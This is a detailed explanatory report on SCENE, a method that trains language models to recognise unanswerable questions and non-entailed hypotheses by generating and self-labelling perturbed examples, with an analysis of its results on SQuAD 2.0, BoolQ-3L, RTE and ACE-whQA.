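# SCENE: making negative training examples from positive ones

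## Why models need examples of questions that have no answer

SCENE trains a language model to recognise questions that a passage does not answer, and claims that a text does not support, when the training data contains neither. It automatically creates and labels counterfactuals, which are slightly altered copies of ordinary training examples, and trains the model on them. Fu, Godbole and Jia, of the University of Southern California, introduced the method in *SCENE* (2023), a paper at EMNLP, a major natural language processing conference. The name stands for "Self-labeled Counterfactuals for Extrapolating to Negative Examples".

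In this report, a positive example is a question whose answer is in the passage, or a hypothesis that follows from its premise. A negative example is a question the passage does not answer, or a hypothesis that does not follow from its premise.

### Selecting a span, whatever the question

In extractive question answering, a system receives a passage and a question and answers by selecting a span of consecutive words from the passage. The standard dataset for the task is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues described in *SQuAD* (2016). Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, read Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote up to five questions on each and highlighted the answers. The dataset holds 107,785 question-answer pairs from 536 articles. For example, one worker asked what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer in the paragraph is "gravity".

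Researchers usually report two scores. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives credit for overlapping words and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of reference words that occur in the prediction), averaged over all questions. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, describe a model that selects "Charles III" where the reference is "King Charles III". Exact match counts this as wrong, but F1 is 0.8 because precision is 1 and recall is 2/3. There is no partial credit on a question with no answer. A system scores 1 if it abstains (declines to answer) and 0 otherwise.

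Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has its answer in the accompanying paragraph. A typical model gives each span in the passage a probability, with the probabilities summing to one, and outputs the most probable span. It does this for any question, even one on a different subject. Adding a NoAns label that competes with the spans doesn't fix this by itself, because NoAns is never the right output when every training question has an answer, so training pushes its probability towards zero. Fu and colleagues' model, trained on SQuAD 1.1 alone, scored 0.0 on questions without an answer.

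Guaranteed answers also distort what a model learns about ordinary questions. If the answer is always somewhere in the paragraph, a model can usually find it by picking a span of the right type near words that match the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, showed this by adding one misleading sentence to each paragraph. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a strong system of the time correctly chose John Elway. The added sentence said that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, and the system switched to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published systems, such sentences cut average F1 from 75% to 36%. Jia and Liang called this weakness overstability, meaning that the systems could not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares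 words with it.

The same difficulty arises with entailment, the relation between a premise and a hypothesis that follows from it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example whose premise is that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The premise entails that at least three people are on the dock. It leaves open whether she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and it contradicts the hypothesis that she takes no money for them. A model that has seen only entailed hypotheses can score perfectly in training by labelling every hypothesis as entailed. Question answering is close to a special case of entailment, since a span is a correct answer only if the passage entails that it is.

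### SQuAD 2.0 and its hand-written negatives

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) addressed the gap by introducing SQuAD 2.0. The dataset keeps the existing SQuAD questions and adds 53,775 unanswerable ones about the same paragraphs, written by crowdworkers. Each unanswerable question had to be relevant to its paragraph, because otherwise a model could reject it by counting shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asks for. Otherwise, a model could reject a question that asks for a company simply because the paragraph doesn't mention one.

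Workers saw a whole article, with the answerable questions from 2016 beside each paragraph for inspiration, and wrote up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph. They then highlighted the plausible wrong answer to each question. They earned $10.50 an hour, and the recommended time was seven minutes per paragraph, compared with four for the answerable questions.

One paragraph from the article on the Endangered Species Act lists several conservation measures: the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker wrote the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph gives the treaty's date and purpose but not its name. The plausible wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", the name of a conservation law that appears a few words after the treaty. A model that only matches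 words and types would choose this answer. To abstain, a model must recognize that the name belongs to a different item in the list.

When systems or human test-takers wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they chose exactly the worker's plausible answer about half the time. The team inspected 100 of the questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7 could be answered.

Paying people for this would have been wasteful if a program could do it, so the team compared their questions with two automatic kinds of negative. For the first they used TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight, to pair each question with a different paragraph from the same article. For the second they borrowed Jia and Liang's rules, which replace names and numbers with similar ones and other words with their antonyms. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes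 a question about NBC and foreign distribution. They trained and tested three systems on each kind of negative separately, with these F1 scores:

| System (2018) | TF-IDF pairing | Rule-based edits | Human-written (SQuAD 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocQA + ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The answerable test questions were the same in all three columns, and each test mixed them with negatives in roughly equal numbers. Only the source of the negatives changed, and the best system scored 15.4 points lower with human-written questions than with TF-IDF pairs. With rule-based negatives it scored 89.6, higher than its 85.8 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set, which has no negatives. The two test sets differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but the rule-based negatives seem to have been easier than the ordinary questions.

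TF-IDF often retrieved paragraphs that were barely relevant, so a model could recognize them by the mismatch in topic. The rules produce only a few kinds of change, so a model trained on thousands of such examples can learn to look for the swapped word. Human writers produced more varied questions. Entity swaps made up 21% of the inspected sample and antonyms 20%, but the largest group, 24%, was questions about something the paragraph doesn't state, such as who discovered a bacterium that the text mentions only as the cause of the Black Death.

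The experiment did not test whether training on easy negatives helps a model reject hard ones, a question that matters for SCENE. Each system was tested on the kind of negative it had trained on, so the scores measure only how easily a model learns to spot that kind. Training on easy negatives probably helps little with hard ones, since learning to reject off-topic paragraphs teaches a model nothing that would rule out the Bald Eagle Protection Act as an answer. Fu and colleagues later tested this directly.

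These scores are now out of date. Human accuracy on the SQuAD 2.0 test set was 89.5 F1, more than 23 points above the best system of 2018, but by 2020 Sen and Saffari reported that models had passed the human baseline. By June 2021 the top entry on Stanford University's public leaderboard scored 93.2. Those systems had 43,498 negatives, written by people, to learn from in the official training set. They learned to abstain on questions like these, which left open what to do for a task or domain where nobody has written any.

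### Confidence scores and invented examples

One way around the shortage is to use no negatives and let the model abstain when its confidence is low. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied a version of this idea in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, which asked when a model should decline to answer on unfamiliar data. They trained a model on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and a second dataset it had never seen, such as trivia or news questions. Every question had an answer, and the aim was to answer as many as possible while maintaining a set level of accuracy.

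Answering only when the probability of the top span exceeded a threshold worked poorly on the mixture because the model was overconfident on unfamiliar data. At a top probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on unfamiliar data. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a calibrator, a small separate classifier that predicts whether the main model's answer is correct. Its inputs were the passage length, the answer length and the five highest probabilities, and it was trained on SQuAD questions plus a sample from a third dataset not used in the test. At 80% accuracy, the system answered 56% of questions with the calibrator and 48% with the probability threshold.

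Kamath and colleagues then tried the same tools on SQuAD 2.0, treating low confidence as a prediction of NoAns. The calibrator reached 54.0 exact match and the plain threshold 53.1, while always giving the most common response would have scored 48.9. So confidence barely predicts whether an answer exists. They concluded that the two problems are very different. The model often gets unfamiliar questions right, even though they look unlike the training data. But a model trained only on SQuAD 1.1 gets every unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 wrong, because these look just like the questions it was trained to answer. The model has to learn from examples what separates the 1937 treaty question from an ordinary one.

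Those examples need not come from people. In a 2022 seminar talk, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation*, Jia previewed work on synthesised examples for open-set recognition, which means noticing inputs that belong to none of the classes a model was trained on. Xu, Ren and Jia described the full method, CoNAL, in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (2022) and presented it at the ACL conference in 2023. CoNAL applies to classifiers that sort texts by topic, emotion or the like. It uses a large language model to write examples of classes missing from the training data.

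Generating the texts takes two prompts. The first gives GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, the known labels, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones. A thesaurus filter then removes new labels that are synonyms of known ones. The second prompt has GPT-J, a smaller model, write a text for a randomly chosen new label, and includes one real example of each known class to set the style. In an experiment on emotions in tweets, Xu and colleagues withheld "sadness" from training and removed it from the generated labels, but GPT-3 still generated "despair" and "disappointment", which are close to "sadness" in meaning.

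Many of the generated texts are faulty. In a sample of news items, about half belonged to a class the classifier already knew. An older training objective, which pushes the classifier towards complete uncertainty on every generated text, therefore did harm: on one small dataset, accuracy on the known classes fell from 96.6% to 71.3%. Xu and colleagues used a milder penalty, which they added to the ordinary training loss:

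average of max(0, c(generated) − c(real))

Here c is the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability of its top label, and the average is over pairs of one generated and one real text. The penalty is zero whenever the classifier is less confident on the generated text than on the real one, so it doesn't have to be maximally unsure about any text.

Across four datasets, the method beat the best earlier one by 2.3 points on the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which summarises accuracy as the classifier answers more or fewer inputs. It also gained 5.5 points on AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates known from unseen classes (50% is chance). Accuracy on the known classes barely changed.

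Fu and colleagues credit Xu and colleagues' work as the inspiration for generating text with a language model and then filtering it. But SCENE makes new examples by small edits to old ones, which Xu and colleagues had decided against, partly because changing a single word can alter a sentence's meaning unpredictably. Such changes are a nuisance when training a topic classifier but useful for question answering, because a small edit that happens to remove the answer yields the kind of near miss that crowdworkers took seven minutes a paragraph to write.

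### Subtle negatives without human writers

Fu and colleagues avoid human writers because they cost money for every new task and domain, and because people under time pressure fall back on habits that bias the data in ways a model can exploit. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on entailment data without the premises. It still correctly labelled 67% of the hypotheses in SNLI, a large crowdsourced collection, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Words like "nobody" and "never" signalled a contradiction, because the quickest way to contradict a statement is to negate it.

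SQuAD 2.0 has traces of the same habit. When Sen and Saffari inserted a negation into every test question, a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 almost never repeated its old answer. The model may have understood the negation, or it may have learned to abstain whenever it saw one, since 85% of the training questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" were unanswerable. Such cues are only weakly predictive across the dataset, however. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) found that a classifier that saw only the question judged answerability correctly 63% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, where chance is 50%, while a leading system that also saw the passage reached 94%. Bias is therefore a strong argument against human writers for entailment but a modest one for question answering, where cost is the better argument.

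SCENE's task is to produce negative examples from positive ones alone, without paying people to write the questions or check which ones lack an answer. Each question must be as close to its passage as the 1937 treaty question is to its own.

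## How SCENE writes, filters and labels new examples

SCENE takes a question whose answer is in the passage, replaces some of its words, and uses the model being trained to decide whether the new question still has an answer. Because no person checks that decision, much of the procedure is meant to keep it reliable.

Fu and colleagues first train RoBERTa-base, a small language model by current standards, in the ordinary way on the roughly 87,500 training questions of SQuAD 1.1. A marker at the beginning of the input stands for NoAns, and the model abstains if it gives the marker a higher probability than any span.

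### Easy negatives first

After training on positives alone, the model never predicts NoAns. If SCENE used its predictions as labels, every rewritten question would get a span as its label, and the model would learn to answer questions that have no answer. Fu and colleagues therefore get the first negatives from two other sources that take little effort to use.

Shuffle pairs each question with a random passage from the same batch, the group of 32 examples that the model processes in one training step. It labels the pair NoAns, or drops it if the passage is the question's original one. In one example, Shuffle pairs a passage about zinc oxide in an ancient Indian text with a question about when Seoul Semiconductor released an LED.

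Retrieval ranks all the training passages by their similarity to the question, using BM25, a measure of word overlap similar to TF-IDF. It then takes the highest-ranked passage that doesn't contain the answer string. For example, one question asks which ancient text is believed to mention zinc oxide. The answer is the Charaka Samhita, and Retrieval finds a passage on the industrial uses of zinc in the United States. The topic now matches, so the model has to read more closely. But the check covers only the exact string, so a passage that gives the same answer in other words would wrongly be labeled NoAns.

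For the first 100 steps, the model trains on the original questions and these easy negatives, without any rewrites. That covers 3,200 original questions, or under 4% of one pass through the data (calculated from the batch size, not reported in the paper). This stage can be short because it only has to make NoAns a possible prediction. The easy negatives stay in the training data afterwards.

### Rewriting the question

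Fu and colleagues call a rewrite a perturbation. To make one, SCENE first draws the share of words to mask from a Beta(2,5) distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and favours low values. The mean is about 29%, and the most likely value is 20%. About one draw in nine exceeds 50%, so most rewrites keep most of the question, but a few are almost new.

BART-large, a language model trained to restore damaged text, then fills the gaps, using more or fewer words than the original had. For example, one original question was which state the American Idol contestant Chris Daughtry is from, and the answer in the passage is North Carolina. The rewritten question is "What state is American Idol contestant Audrina Patridge and Chris Daughtry from?" The passage doesn't mention Patridge, so it no longer answers the question.

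BART receives only the question, not the passage, so it fills a gap with something plausible for that kind of question, whether or not the passage contains it. A random edit can therefore make the question unanswerable from the passage while keeping it on topic. When Fu and colleagues call such a question hard, they mean only that it shares many words with an answerable one, and its language may be simple.

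### Filtering and self-labelling

SCENE then decides whether to keep the rewrite and what label to give it. It uses the model's current predictions on the original question and the rewrite, the known answer to the original, and the output of a paraphrase detector. The detector is a separate RoBERTa-base classifier trained on Quora Question Pairs, a collection of question pairs labelled by whether they mean the same thing. It compares the two questions without using the passage.

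| Detector's verdict | Prediction on original | Prediction on rewrite | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Correct | Same | Keep, with the original answer as label |
| Paraphrase | Correct | Different | Discard |
| Paraphrase | Wrong | Same | Discard |
| Paraphrase | Wrong | Different | Discard |
| Not a paraphrase | Correct | Same | Keep, with the original answer as label |
| Not a paraphrase | Correct | Different | Keep, with the new prediction as label |
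| Not a paraphrase | Wrong | Same | Discard |
| Not a paraphrase | Wrong | Different | Keep, with the new prediction as label |

When the model's prediction stays the same, SCENE keeps the rewrite if that prediction is the correct answer to the original question, whatever the detector finds. When the prediction changes, SCENE keeps the rewrite only if the detector finds a change of meaning. If the prediction changes but the detector finds no change of meaning, either the detector or the model has made a mistake, and there is no way to tell which.

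A rewrite therefore gets the label NoAns only if the model selects a span for the original question and abstains on the rewrite, and the detector finds that the meaning has changed. If the model abstains on both questions, SCENE discards the rewrite, because NoAns is the wrong answer to the original. This prevents a model that has begun to abstain on everything from producing more NoAns labels for itself.

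Two kinds of bad label still pass the filters. In the last row of the table, the model gets the original question wrong, yet SCENE accepts its answer to an altered question about the same passage. The correct answer to the original is available, so SCENE could discard these cases too, but this would leave fewer examples.

The other problem arises when a rewrite changes a question's meaning but not the model's prediction. Fu and colleagues keep these rewrites because two different questions can have the same answer. But the rewritten question may be unanswerable even though the model still predicts the old answer, and SCENE then trains the model to keep giving that answer.

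SCENE can label a rewrite NoAns only if the model already leans that way. The model probably still learns from these labels because they turn a slight preference into a firm target. Suppose the model gives NoAns a probability of 40% and its best span 30%. SCENE treats NoAns as the correct answer, and training on it raises the probability of NoAns for that question and similar ones, which may include questions the model would have answered before.

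### Two rewrites, step by step

One SQuAD passage describes endospores, the highly resistant, dormant structures that certain bacteria can form. The original question is "What are highly resistant dormant structures of certain gram-positive bacteria called?" BART replaces three of its eleven words, about the average share, and the new question is about "highly contagious strains" of those bacteria. The model predicts NoAns for the new question. SCENE kept the example, so the detector must have found a change of meaning, and the model must have predicted a span for the original question. Assuming that span was "endospores", the example fits the sixth row of the table, so its new label is NoAns.

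With the same rewrite, if the model had answered "endospores" to both questions, the fifth row would have applied, and SCENE would have trained the model to call contagious strains endospores. If the prediction had changed but the detector had mistakenly classed the two questions as paraphrases, SCENE would have discarded a good negative.

Another passage describes immunization as a viable prevention strategy for diarrheal disease that requires targeting certain pathogens. The original question asks for the "downfall" of immunization, and the answer is the need to target certain pathogens. BART changes "downfall" to "long-term goal", and the model selects "prevention strategy". Because the question's meaning and the model's prediction have both changed, SCENE keeps the rewrite as a new positive example with a different answer. The label is debatable, since a strategy is a means and not a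 goal, but the filter doesn't check whether a new span is correct.

### The training loss

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Fu and colleagues add up four losses for each batch:

L = ℓ_original + λ_SCENE · ℓ_SCENE + λ_Shuf · ℓ_Shuf + λ_Retr · ℓ_Retr

Each ℓ on the right is an average cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label, so it is zero when the model is certain of the label and grows as the probability falls. The first term covers the original questions with their known answers, and the last two cover the Shuffle and Retrieval negatives. The weights λ are 0 or 1, so they turn terms on or off. The main version of SCENE for SQuAD uses Retrieval without Shuffle, and λ_SCENE changes from 0 to 1 after the first 100 steps.

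The term for the rewrites is:

ℓ_SCENE = (1/m) · Σ δ · ℓ(f(G(q), p), ỹ)

The sum runs over the m examples in the batch. G(q) is the rewritten question, p is the passage, and f gives the model's probabilities. The label ỹ is the model's top prediction on the rewrite. δ is 1 for rewrites the filter keeps and 0 for those it discards. The sum is divided by m, not by the number of rewrites kept, so a batch with many discards has less influence on the model.

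SCENE uses the current model to make new rewrites and labels for every batch. A fixed model run once over the whole dataset before training would miss many subtle negatives if it had seen only easy ones, and its mistakes would stay in the data throughout training. With fresh labels, a rewrite that would have kept its old answer at step 200 may get NoAns at step 2,000. The model's errors can also feed back into training, which is one reason to combine its predictions with a detector that doesn't change.

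Training on a model's own labels is called self-training. Usually a "teacher" model labels existing unlabelled examples, and a "student" model trains on them. In SCENE, one model is both teacher and student, and BART writes the examples.

Fu and colleagues allow no human-written negatives at any stage of training, so they can't use such examples to decide when to stop or which version of the model to keep. They fix the settings in advance. For SQuAD, they train for three passes through the data with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

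### Yes/no questions and entailment

For yes/no questions, the positive examples come from BoolQ, a dataset of queries to Google's search engine, each with a passage and the answer Yes or No. The model becomes a classifier with a third class for NoAns, and the rewriting, filtering and self-labelling work as before. SCENE takes its easy negatives from Shuffle alone and leaves out Retrieval, because the test set, BoolQ-3L, gets its unanswerable questions from a similar retrieval method and the model would have trained on the same kind of negatives it was tested on.

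The filter is probably weaker for yes/no questions, because a model can often guess the right answer. In extractive question answering, a model seldom selects the right span by luck, so a correct prediction on the original example is some evidence that it has understood the passage.

SCENE needs a bigger change to handle entailment. Fu and colleagues use only the 1,249 training pairs from RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) in which the hypothesis follows from the premise. BART rewrites the premise but not the hypothesis. If the detector finds that the new premise is not a paraphrase of the old one, SCENE labels the pair "not entailment". This rule doesn't use the model's own predictions, so it is no longer self-labelling, despite the method's name, and SCENE can produce negatives from the start without Shuffle. SCENE doesn't use retrieval here because the dataset has too few hypotheses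 to search.

SCENE leaves the hypothesis unchanged, so the same sentence appears in both positive and negative examples. A model therefore can't get the label from the hypothesis alone, which classifiers could do with the crowdsourced SNLI data.

The labelling rule is cruder, however, because a premise can change in meaning and still support the hypothesis. For example, the premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock supports the hypothesis that at least three people are on the dock. If BART changes the bamboo sticks to flowers, the new premise is not a paraphrase but still supports that hypothesis, so SCENE would wrongly label the pair "not entailment". The detector was also trained on pairs of questions, whereas premises are statements, so it may be less accurate here than on SQuAD.

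### What the rewrites look like

Fu and colleagues sorted the negatives that SCENE generated from SQuAD into the categories that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang had used for SQuAD 2.0, and added one for badly formed questions:

| Type of question labelled NoAns | SCENE | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Name, number or date swapped for another | 28% | 21% |
| Condition that nothing in the passage meets | 23% | 4% |
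| Wording incompatible with what the passage does answer | 15% | 15% |
| Other question the passage leaves open | 10% | 24% |
| Antonym | 2% | 20% |
| Negation added or removed | 2% | 9% |
| Answerable after all | 5% | 7% |
| Ill-formed | 15% | 0% |

A fifth of SCENE's negatives are faulty (the last two rows combined). Most of the faulty ones are clumsy questions rather than mislabeled ones, and the share that are answerable is about the same as in the human-written set. The mix of types differs more. Crowdworkers often used an antonym or a negation, but BART, which has no special training to produce either, tends to add details that the passage doesn't support, such as the second American Idol contestant.

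The paper also shows eight randomly chosen rewrites, and some are poor. One is "What type of theatrical production will Pope Paul visit the Vatican?", which is ungrammatical and has the span "colourful military" as its label. Another comes from a passage about an agreement that extended trade regulations until August 1, 1942. BART changes "did" to "will" in a question about how long the amendment extended them. Most readers would still give the same date, but the label is NoAns.

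A handpicked example in the paper changes tense in a similar way. A question about when Everton's board fired its manager becomes "When will the football club finally fire Smith?" If such cases are common, a model could learn to treat the future tense as a sign of NoAns, much as it may learn to treat "never" as one from SQuAD 2.0.

Some random samples are good. In one, "When did pragmatism arise?" becomes "Where did pragmatism arise?", and the label changes from a period to "Harvard in the 1870s".

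Anyone rebuilding SCENE can check its output in the same way, by reading a random sample of rewrites beside their passages. It would make sense to take separate samples of the questions labelled NoAns, those given a new span and those that keep the original answer. The percentages above cover only the first group, so they do not measure how often SCENE attaches a span to a question that has no answer. Comparing samples from early and late in training would also show whether the labels improve.

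### Computing cost

Fu and colleagues report that training on SQuAD 1.1 takes about 9 hours with SCENE and Retrieval, compared with 2 hours without them. Each original question adds one Retrieval negative and one SCENE rewrite, which triples the number of examples. Training also slows from 12 examples a second to 8 because BART and the paraphrase detector must run at the same time.

These hours seem to cover a single pass through the data, since 262,527 examples at 8 a second take just over 9 hours. The listed settings call for three passes, so a full run may take about 27 hours, compared with 6. That still costs much less than paying human writers. At the pay and times that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang gave, and with five questions per paragraph, writing the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 would take about 1,250 hours and cost about $13,000 in wages. Neither paper gives this estimate.

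## What the experiments found and how to read them

Fu and colleagues measure how much of the benefit of real negatives SCENE delivers. For each task, they train RoBERTa-base on positive examples alone, on the same positives with SCENE, and on the full dataset with its real negatives. They then test all three models on data that includes real negatives and calculate the share of the gap closed:

share of the gap closed = (SCENE − positives only) / (full dataset − positives only)

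A share of 0% means SCENE does no better than training on positives alone, and 100% means it does as well as training on real negatives.

### Subtle negatives: SQuAD 2.0

The SQuAD 2.0 test has 11,873 questions, half of them unanswerable. A model trained on positives alone scores 91.5 F1 on the answerable half and 0 on the unanswerable half, or 45.7 overall. Training on SQuAD 2.0 itself gives 83.2, and SCENE with Retrieval gives 71.8. SCENE with Retrieval therefore closes 69.6% of the gap between training on positives alone and training on SQuAD 2.0, since (71.8 − 45.7) / (83.2 − 45.7) = 0.696.

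The paper prints this share for SCENE with Retrieval only. The other shares below come from applying the same formula to the paper's F1 scores:

| Method | Answerable | Unanswerable | All | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives only | 91.5 | 0.0 | 45.7 | 0% |
| Shuffle | 91.3 | 3.4 | 47.3 | 4% |
| Always abstaining | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.1 | 12% |
| Best confidence threshold | 40.2 | 68.8 | 54.5 | 23% |
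| Shuffle + SCENE | 86.5 | 40.8 | 63.7 | 48% |
| Retrieval | 85.5 | 43.1 | 64.2 | 49% |
| Retrieval + SCENE | 81.4 | 62.2 | 71.8 | 69.6% |
| Real negatives (SQuAD 2.0) | 84.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 100% |

The scale starts low. A program that abstained on every question would close 12% of the gap without reading anything.

Fu and colleagues chose the best confidence threshold for the positive-only model using labelled examples from the target dataset, which SCENE does not use, but the model still scored only 54.5. Across three training runs, the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions each had a standard deviation of more than 7 points, while the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.1. So when the score on one half of the test rose, the score on the other fell by about as much. This agrees with Kamath and colleagues' finding that confidence barely predicts whether a SQuAD 2.0 question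 has an answer.

The table also shows whether easy negatives teach a model to reject hard ones. Random pairs hardly help. A model trained with Shuffle abstains on 3.4% of the unanswerable questions. Retrieval raises this to 43.1%, which is a lot for a method that only changes the passage. *AGent* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023) found less transfer with a more elaborate way of re-matching questions and passages. Its six models averaged 29.6 F1 on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions.

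Adding SCENE to Retrieval gains 19.1 points on unanswerable questions and loses 4.1 on answerable ones. Abstaining more often can't easily explain this result. If the Retrieval model replaced its answers with NoAns at random until it lost 4.1 points on answerable questions, its score on unanswerable ones would rise only to about 46 (calculated from the table, not reported in the paper). With SCENE, the score is 62.2, so the model seems to learn something from the rewrites about which questions have answers. A stricter comparison would make the Retrieval model abstain more often on the questions where it is least confident, but Fu and colleagues don't report one.

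The score on answerable questions falls by 10.1 points in total, from 91.5 with positives alone to 81.4 with SCENE with Retrieval. Training with real negatives also lowers it, but by 6.9 points, since any model that can abstain will sometimes do so wrongly. Whether the drop is worth accepting depends on how often questions lack an answer. If abstaining on an answerable question is no worse than answering it wrongly, the scores imply that SCENE with Retrieval beats the positive-only model once about 14% of questions are unanswerable.

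SCENE does little when real negatives are already available. Adding it to SQuAD 2.0 training raises the overall score from 83.2 to 83.4, with a gain on unanswerable questions and a nearly equal loss on answerable ones. Fu and colleagues attribute this to synthetic negatives being weaker than human-written ones from the same source as the test set.

### Yes/no questions: BoolQ-3L

The largest share of the gap closed in the paper is for yes/no questions, but SCENE contributes very little of it. On BoolQ-3L, training on positives alone gives 38.9% accuracy and training on real negatives gives 82.8%. Shuffle with SCENE reaches 78.1%, which closes 89.3% of that gap. Shuffle without SCENE reaches 77.5%, which closes 88% by the same formula, so SCENE's rewrites add 0.6 points of accuracy.

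Random pairing probably does so well because of how the test set was built. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2022), in *Yes, No or IDK*, took half of BoolQ's questions and matched each with the passage that shared the most nouns and verbs with it. Two of them inspected 100 of the resulting test pairs and agreed that 95 were correctly labelled as unanswerable. One counted 43 passages that had nothing to do with the question, and the other counted 63. Many of these negatives therefore resemble the off-topic pairs that Shuffle makes, and few are likely to be as subtle as those in SQuAD 2.0.

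Even the 0.6-point difference depends on how the scores are averaged. Fu and colleagues give unanswerable questions half the total weight, although they make up a third of the test set. Adding SCENE to Shuffle raises accuracy on these questions from 78.4% to 81.7%, but lowers it from 79.9% to 77.1% on questions whose answer is Yes and from 73.6% to 71.7% on those whose answer is No. If every question counts equally, Shuffle alone scores about 77.8% and Shuffle with SCENE about 77.3%. The paper doesn't give these two figures, which assume that about 62% of the answerable questions have the answer Yes, as in BoolQ's training data. The BoolQ-3L results are thus good evidence that a model can learn to abstain without real negatives, but they give almost no reason to think it needs SCENE to do so.

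### Entailment: RTE

On RTE, by contrast, random pairing barely helps and the rewrites do most of the work:

| Training data | Accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed pairs only | 52.7% | 0% |
| With Shuffle | 54.2% | 6% |
| With SCENE | 64.3% | 43% |
| With Shuffle and SCENE | 67.9% | 56.1% |
| Full dataset | 79.8% | 100% |

The paper reports only the 56.1%, but the other shares can be calculated from its accuracies. A model needs no skill to get the first row's result, because labeling every pair as entailed gets 146 of the 277 test pairs right (52.7%).

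The paper reports no error estimate for RTE, but with only 277 test pairs, chance can affect the scores noticeably. The standard error of an accuracy p on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.8 percentage points for 67.9% on 277 pairs. This gives a 95% interval of about 62% to 73%. If the two reference scores are treated as exact, SCENE could have closed anywhere from 36% to 76% of the gap. Its improvement over the positive-only model is 42 pairs, which is very unlikely to be luck. The difference between SCENE with and without Shuffle is only 10 pairs, too few to tell whether Shuffle helps.

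Fu and colleagues mention averaging three runs only for extractive question answering. Every RTE score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 277, such as 188 for 67.9%, so these scores probably come from single runs. If so, the randomness of training adds further uncertainty.

Two table captions in the paper wrongly describe 89.3% on BoolQ-3L and 56.1% on RTE as shares of the performance of a model trained on the full dataset. These figures are shares of the gap. The shares of performance are about 94% and 85%.

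### Out-of-domain questions: ACE-whQA

SQuAD 2.0 and the training data both come from Wikipedia, so Fu and colleagues used ACE-whQA for an out-of-domain test. Sulem, Hay and Roth built this dataset for *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (2021) from ACE, a collection of texts with the events marked. Its questions are simple, and each asks where or when an event in a single sentence happened. It has 238 answerable questions and about 500 unanswerable ones, which are either competitive or non-competitive. A question is competitive if the sentence contains something of the right type to be the answer. Given "John was born in New York", for example, a model might answer "New York" when asked where John married. Asking when John was born would be non-competitive, because the sentence contains no date or time.

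Sulem and colleagues found that a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 did very badly on these questions, even though they look trivial. Their BERT-large, a bigger model than RoBERTa-base, scored 81.0 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, but on ACE-whQA it abstained on only 21% of the competitive questions and 28% of the non-competitive ones. Training it first on MNLI, a large entailment dataset, raised these rates to 46% and 76%. So human-written negatives had taught the model to abstain on one kind of question, but not to detect missing information in general.

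Fu and colleagues report these F1 scores for RoBERTa-base, with the average giving equal weight to answerable and unanswerable questions:

| Method | Answerable | Competitive | Non-competitive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives only | 86.8 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 45.6 |
| Best confidence threshold | 57.5 | 68.9 | 93.4 | 69.3 |
| Shuffle | 78.0 | 46.3 | 76.3 | 69.7 |
| Retrieval | 65.4 | 68.1 | 86.9 | 71.4 |
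| Retrieval + SCENE | 61.7 | 73.8 | 95.3 | 73.1 |
| Real negatives (SQuAD 2.0) | 78.6 | 31.7 | 60.2 | 62.3 |
| Real negatives + SCENE | 56.9 | 75.4 | 91.3 | 70.1 |

SCENE with Retrieval beats training on SQuAD 2.0 by 10.8 points without using any human-written negatives. But every other method in the table also beats it, except training on positives alone. Even Shuffle, which was almost useless on SQuAD 2.0, beats the human-written negatives by 7.4 points here. Shuffle and Retrieval together reach 72.8, within 0.3 points of SCENE with Retrieval, and that difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The result is stronger evidence that SQuAD 2.0's negatives transfer poorly to these questions than that SCENE works well.

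The SQuAD 2.0 score also varies between studies. In *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, Tran and Kretchmar (2024) trained RoBERTa-base on the same dataset. Over five runs, it averaged 66.0 F1 on the answerable questions, 57.8 on the competitive ones and 77.1 on the non-competitive ones. Combining these scores in Fu and colleagues' way gives 66.7, which would cut SCENE's lead from 10.8 points to 6.4. Training the same model on the same data can evidently produce models that abstain quite differently, perhaps because of small differences in the training settings.

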